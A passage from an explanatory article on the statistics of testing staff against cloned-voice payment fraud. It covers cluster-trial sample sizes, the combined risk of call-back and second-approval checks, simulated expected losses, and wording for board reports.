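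Testing the same people repeatedly causes a similar problem, because of the lasting differences in susceptibility that Hydari and colleagues measured. If the pump company calls each of its four payment staff five times, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 20 tests are equivalent to about 11 independent tests. The upper bound after no failures is then 24% instead of 14%. This bound applies only to these four people and could change if one of them leaves.

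### The cost of comparing two programmes

Suppose a company wants to know whether live practice works better than its usual course. It expects 20% of staff to fail after the course and hopes that practice will halve that. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the improvement is real. The usual approximation for the number of tests in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

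The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With failure rates of 20% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 tests per group. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 900 per group.

These figures don't yet account for correlation within teams. If that correlation is 0.2, the requirement depends heavily on how many people the company tests in each team.

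| People tested per team | Tests per group | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 360 | 72 |
| 10 | 560 | 56 |
| 20 | 960 | 48 |

The company needs more than 40 teams in each group, however many people it tests per team. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) recommends adding teams rather than enlarging them. It also recommends measuring the outcome before the trial, which can make the comparison more precise without adding teams.

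A company with 24 regional finance teams could assign 12 teams to each group and test five people per team. Each group's 60 tests would count as about 33 independent tests. Even if live practice eliminated failures, a trial of this size would miss the effect about a third of the time. The chance of missing it is probably higher, because this calculation omits a further correction that Hemming and Taljaard recommend for trials with fewer than about 40 teams.

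The number of usable results can also be far smaller than the number of people invited. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, a phishing study in health care, researchers randomly assigned about 830 staff to two questionnaires, one of which contained a message meant to change their behaviour. Only 42 completed one and 40 the other.

Small trials can still detect very large differences. If nobody fails among 20 people who practised and two fail among 20 who didn't, chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.49 by Fisher's exact test). If five of those who didn't practise fail, p falls to 0.047. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* makes the same point about medical trials, where a group with no adverse events can provide clear evidence if the other group has enough of them.

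### Combining the checks

Suppose employees believe the caller in 30% of attempts and skip the call-back in 20% of those cases, and the second approver then approves 10% of the resulting payments. The organisation would lose money in 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.6% of attempts, or about one in 167.

The 10% must be the approver's consent rate for requests that have already got past the first employee. A rate taken from an audit of ordinary requests is probably too low. In a fraud like Joan's, the approver hears from a sincere colleague that the chief executive has confirmed the payment and that nobody may discuss it. If secrecy makes the approver consent in 80% of such cases, 4.8% of attempts (0.30 × 0.20 × 0.80) end in a loss. That is eight times the risk calculated with the 10% rate, even though the approver is just as strict with ordinary requests.

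Simple multiplication is also too optimistic because criminals differ in skill. Suppose half of callers are clumsy. Employees believe 10% of them, and the approver would consent to 2% of their requests. For the skilful half, the figures are 50% and 18%. The averages are still 30% and 10%, and employees still skip 20% of call-backs, but 0.9% of attempts now lead to a loss, rather than the 0.6% found by multiplying the averages.

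Measuring this dependence with live calls takes many calls, because few requests reach the second approver. At the rates above, only six requests in 100 calls would do so. In the earlier example of 20 staged calls, five reached the approver, who let four through. That is also 80%, but with five cases the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

The company can instead start the test at the approval stage. It prepares 40 payment requests with no proper call-back record and places them in a test copy of the payment system. Half of them, chosen at random, also include a note from a colleague saying that the chief executive confirmed the payment by phone and wants it kept secret. Each approver should receive both kinds, so that one unusually strict person doesn't distort the comparison.

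Suppose the approvers approve two of the 20 plain requests and 16 of the 20 secret ones. The 95% ranges are 1% to 32% and 56% to 94%, so even this small test shows that approval depends strongly on whether the request is secret. If 6% of attempts reach the approver, the overall chance of loss is between 0.1% and 1.9% for plain requests and between 3.4% and 5.7% for secret ones. The real ranges are wider because the 6% is an estimate and the same few approvers judge all the requests. Approvers may also be stricter than usual if they know they are using a test copy, but this should affect both kinds of request, so the gap between the two rates is more reliable than either rate.

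### Expected loss

Expected loss per year is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the average loss when it does. The pump company can count attempts from its list of refused and abandoned requests, though it will miss some. It should calculate the average loss from the amounts left after recovery, which was $330,000 in Joan's case. The largest payment that two people can release on their own is a rough upper limit on a single loss.

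Suppose the company chooses these inputs and thinks each has a 90% chance of lying between its low and high values. It estimates the chance of loss at less than 4.8% because not every criminal will demand secrecy.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt causes a loss | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
| Average loss after recovery | $110,000 | $330,000 | $990,000 |

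Multiplying the middle values gives about $40,000 a year. Multiplying the low values gives $3,300 and the high values $475,000, but all three inputs are very unlikely to be at the same extreme. Quigley and colleagues warn that combining cautious probabilities in this way makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

A simulation gives a more sensible range. The analyst draws a random value for each input, multiplies the three, and repeats this several thousand times. If each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results fall between about $9,000 and $173,000. The expected loss is the average of all the results, about $59,000. It is higher than the middle result because a few very large values pull it up. The calculation treats the inputs as unrelated, so the range should be wider if, for example, the most persuasive criminals also ask for the most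 money.

Replacing the average with a "cautious" upper bound can lead to bad decisions because it can make a serious outcome look less likely. Winkler and colleagues give the example of Smith's newborn daughter, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that upper bound gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the best estimate of the false-positive rate gives 5.3%.

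In a fraud budget, the same habit exaggerates the value of every new control. A product that halves the chance of loss is worth about $30,000 a year to this company based on the average figure, but seems to be worth $238,000 if the company uses all the high values.

If fraudsters make four attempts a year and each has a 3% chance of succeeding, the company has about an 11% chance of losing anything in a given year. It will probably lose nothing for several years and then several hundred thousand dollars at once, so it will almost never lose exactly $59,000 in a year. A year without losses is therefore weak evidence that a new programme has worked.

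### What a board report may claim

The wording should match what the tests could have detected.

| Result | The report may say | The report may not say |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 60 calls to 12 teams | "The failure rate for calls like these is probably below 9%, assuming a within-team correlation of 0.2." | "Our staff can't be fooled by a cloned voice." |
| No failures among 20 trained staff, two among 20 untrained | "The test was too small to tell whether training helped." | "Training eliminated failures." |
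| Approvers consent to two of 20 plain requests and 16 of 20 secret ones | "Secrecy greatly weakens the second approval." | "Secrecy makes approval exactly eight times as likely." |
| Expected loss of $59,000 a year | "On our assumptions, the figure is probably between $9,000 and $173,000." | "We will lose $59,000 next year." |

The report should give the number of people and teams behind each percentage and identify which inputs came from tests and which from judgment. It should also describe the story the callers used and the job roles they called, because the result applies only to that story and those roles.

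If the board wants a tighter bound, auditing payment records would cost much less than making more test calls. If an audit of 300 randomly chosen records found no missed call-backs, the upper bound on the rate of missed call-backs would be near 1%, or somewhat higher if a few clerks handled most of the payments. That bound would apply only to ordinary working days, when nobody was imitating the chief executive.
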